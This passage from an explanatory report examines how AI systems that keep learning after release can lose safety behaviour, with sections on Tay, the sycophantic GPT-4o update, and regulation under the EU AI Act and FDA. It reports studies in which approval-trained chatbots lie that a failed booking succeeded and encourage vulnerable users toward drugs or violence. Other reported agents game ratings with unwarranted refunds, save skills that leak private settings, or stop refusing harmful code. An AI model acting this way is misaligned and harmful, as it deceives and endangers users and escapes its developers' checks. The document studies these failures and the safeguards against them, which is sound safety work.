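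Removing material matters most for models with public weights, because users can switch off any separate guardrail. They can also train the model further on the missing material, so removal makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, shortly after the launch, that outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

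### What a system loses if it may never act

A system that never acts could still learn about causes from people's interventions. It could also propose the experiment it expects to be most informative. A laboratory would run it and add the results to the data for the next training run. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would allow scientific discovery without RL agents. In effect, the system and the laboratory would learn by action together, with people deciding which actions to take. They would learn more slowly than an agent that runs thousands of tests a day.

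Skill gained through practice is harder to replace. RL probably accounts for much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o, and practice made Physical Intelligence's robots faster and more reliable. A company that gave up training by action would lose such gains, while its competitors could keep them. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is therefore more realistic than using it to replace agents completely.

But a guardrail has the same coverage problem as any other passive learner. Agents are valuable partly because they find solutions nobody has recorded, and a predictor trained on records is least able to predict the consequences of those solutions. If the predictor reports its uncertainty accurately, a cautious scaffold will block many harmless new ideas along with the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold for blocking an action would let through more harmless ideas, but also more dangerous ones.

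## Keeping control of a system that keeps learning

Companies are unlikely to give up learning by action, so some will sell systems that keep changing after their safety tests. A safety test covers only the version tested. Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours. If outside experts spent two weeks evaluating one version, Cursor could release about 67 more before they finished.

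Most of those versions would differ very little from the one before, but small changes can add up. Suppose a developer gives every version 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, and the first version answers 2% of them harmfully. If each update raises the true rate by 0.1 percentage points, comparing each version with the previous one won't reveal the change, because chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.4 points. After 67 updates, the true rate is 8.7%, and comparing the latest version with the first would clearly show the increase.

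Stored memory makes testing even harder because every user's copy comes to behave differently, even if the weights never change. An evaluator who starts with an empty memory is therefore testing a system that behaves differently from the ones regular users have.

### Tay and the flattering GPT-4o

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations with Twitter users. Some users coordinated to send it abusive messages. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show whether the rest came from changed weights, stored phrases or the conversation in progress.

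The path from feedback to behaviour is much clearer for GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 and then had to roll back. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update added a new reward to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this feedback changed the model's weights. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

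Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win.

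OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was one of a handful of major updates in a year, so the engineers knew which version to go back to. If the model had been updated every five hours, about 19 versions could have come out between that Thursday and Monday, and the later ones would have learned from users' reactions to the earlier ones.

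### Training on approval

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown that training on approval can produce behavior much worse than flattery. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the users' ratings and had the new version talk to users again.

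In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and rated it well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

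Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. The clues originally suggested that these vulnerable users were gullible, but the result also held with other clues.

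Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. A test can reveal targeted behaviour only if its questions contain the clues that trigger that behaviour. Checking random conversations with real users would help, but a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

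The obvious remedies were not reliable either. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking scenario stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

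Simulated users are easier to exploit than most real ones, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. But the basic mechanism is hard to dismiss, because ratings from real users probably pushed the GPT-4o update in the same direction. OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, so the evidence for targeting comes only from the simulations.

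### Experience that makes agents less careful

An agent can also lose safety behaviour when no one is rating its actions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (how they combine several calls to a model). Models that changed their weights by training on tasks they had invented became less safe in every case, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

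Memory alone made a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B much less likely to refuse requests for harmful code, with no change to its weights. The agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of the harmful requests. With the summaries in its input, it refused 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

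Such a change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds, and its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed, and an evaluator who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning.

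Changing the workflow reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The improved workflow took the seemingly harmless step of combining three generated solutions, but it tended to favour the most detailed one, even when the detail was dangerous. The results for tools are weaker evidence about learning. Agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they reused tools they had written, but there was no comparison with agents that started afresh, so insecure programming may explain much of this.

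In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later separated the effect of experience from the effect of a longer input. They let agents save notes from harmless web tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. As a control, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With other text of the same length |
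|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The notes cover how to get things done but not when to refuse, and retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o less safe. The agents did not recover with further experience, even in runs of more than 800 steps. When they were also given harmful tasks and saved notes about refusing them, they became safer but started refusing harmless requests too.

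*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed individual lessons from one task to another. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends a project's private settings to a team server, and tells the agent to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent finds the saved procedure and writes a script that sends the private settings to an outside address.

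Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, and between tasks they deleted everything except the skills the agents had saved. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during harmless tasks in a new session. An agent without the skills had done the same tasks safely. Learning made the agents more useful in 15 combinations, so a developer who looked only at usefulness could easily choose a dangerous method. However, half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, which is an unusually high share.

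### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Checks on memory have the best experimental support. In Mao and colleagues' method, SafeEvolve, one model marks unsafe passages in each new skill, and another deletes or narrows them without adding anything. The software ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent searches for one, and retires skills that keep appearing in harmful runs. In tests with one agent, OpenClaw, the method reduced the harm rate in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%.

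It also made the agent somewhat less useful in those sessions, because some of the deleted passages had been useful. A variant tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks first and puts the original in reversible quarantine if the repair fails. This variant reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

The agents' notes in Zhao and colleagues' study contained nothing unsafe, so deleting unsafe passages would not solve the problem they found. Shao and colleagues tried telling their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

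Rollback has worked in a real product, but it only undoes changes in the part of the system that the developer restores. If a flattering model has saved notes about its users, the older model will still read those notes after the developer restores its weights. Restoring an earlier version of the memory as well would remove the notes, along with anything useful the system had learned since that version.

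Staged updates and repeated tests are standard practice, but GPT-4o's update shows their main weakness, which is that both can miss a problem nobody thought to measure. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. Experts who tried the model by hand had noticed that something was wrong, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to use each version and discuss it.

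A developer can also keep a frozen reference version and train later versions to stay close to it. In simplified form, the method that *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes minimises

loss on current preferences + λ × distance from earlier approved behaviour.

A larger λ makes the model less likely to drift but also less able to learn. Evidence from related training methods is mixed, and a similar penalty did not stop Golechha and colleagues' models from cheating. A frozen version is more clearly useful as a baseline, since comparing the model against it would reveal the slow rise from 2% to 8.7%.

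*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead chooses which examples to train on. It found that examples calling for large changes to the weights tend to undo safety training, while those calling for moderate changes can teach a new task with little loss of safety. This selection took 51% more computation. Repairing a model afterwards seems harder. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

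To address the tension between adaptability and control, Dupoux and colleagues propose being able to audit, constrain and intervene in System M, the part of their design that decides when and how to learn. The idea is untested because nobody has built the full system. They also warn that a system guided by internal signals such as curiosity might pursue those signals in harmful ways, much as animals can become addicted.

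An audit of the learning rules could find some problems in advance. Cursor's rule for discarding examples with invalid tool calls had a loophole that a careful reader might have spotted. But OpenAI's decision to reward thumbs-up ratings looked sensible, and the trouble came from what the ratings taught the model in combination with other changes. An auditor would therefore need to examine the results of learning as well as the rules. One practical constraint would be to automatically pause learning whenever the system had moved too far from a frozen version, until a person approved the change.

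Developers can also stop a system from learning altogether, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its most capable models in September and October 2026. However, stopping a training run is easier than stopping a product that customers depend on.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

The European Union's AI Act has provisions on systems that keep learning after release, but they cover only high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. A general chatbot or coding assistant does not normally count as high-risk, so the provisions would probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update.

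The European Commission's text of *Article 15* addresses feedback loops by requiring developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs. Suppose a hiring system learns from the performance of the people a company employs. If it wrongly rejects everyone from one college, the company hires nobody from there, and the system never receives the data that would correct it. An offline learner has the same problem because it cannot try the actions it misjudges.

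High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Under the Commission's text of *Article 43*, a system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Changes from learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Commission's text of *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes.

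Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. One reason, according to the preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that some systems continue to learn.

None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them days before the first were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

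The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

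Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In a test with 500 scans that show bleeding and 500 that don't, the approved version finds 470 of the bleeds and raises 40 false alarms. The plan lets the company retrain the software every three months on new scans from hospitals that use it. The company may release the retrained version only if it finds at least 470 bleeds and raises no more than 40 false alarms on a comparable test.

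- **Inside the plan:** a retrained version finds 478 bleeds and raises 38 false alarms. The company can release it under either system of rules, because the regulator has already assessed this kind of change and the test it must pass.
- **Outside the plan:** the company trains the software to detect skull fractures as well. This changes its intended purpose, so the company needs a new assessment, even if the software still finds 478 bleeds.

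If a retrained version found only 455 bleeds, the company would have to keep the old one. The plan also keeps small declines from adding up over many updates, because it compares each update with the approved version instead of the previous update. But the company would need fresh scans for the tests, since a version that fits one set of scans may do worse on others.

It is less certain how the European rule will work for medical devices, because they must also comply with separate EU legislation. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* that it is unclear how the two sets of requirements fit together when a device keeps learning after approval.

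Both the American and the European approaches work best when a manufacturer can say in advance what a system will learn. This is feasible for software that classifies scans but much harder for an agent that writes its own skills, since nobody can list all the skills it might write. A plan for such an agent would probably have to specify what the agent must never learn to do, which tools it may use and how far its behaviour may move from the approved version.

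It is also unclear how the 2026 proposals to regulate frontier AI in the United States would treat learning after release. According to the news site Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. For a model that keeps learning, the important question is how much it may change before the company needs new approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could at least test later versions more easily.
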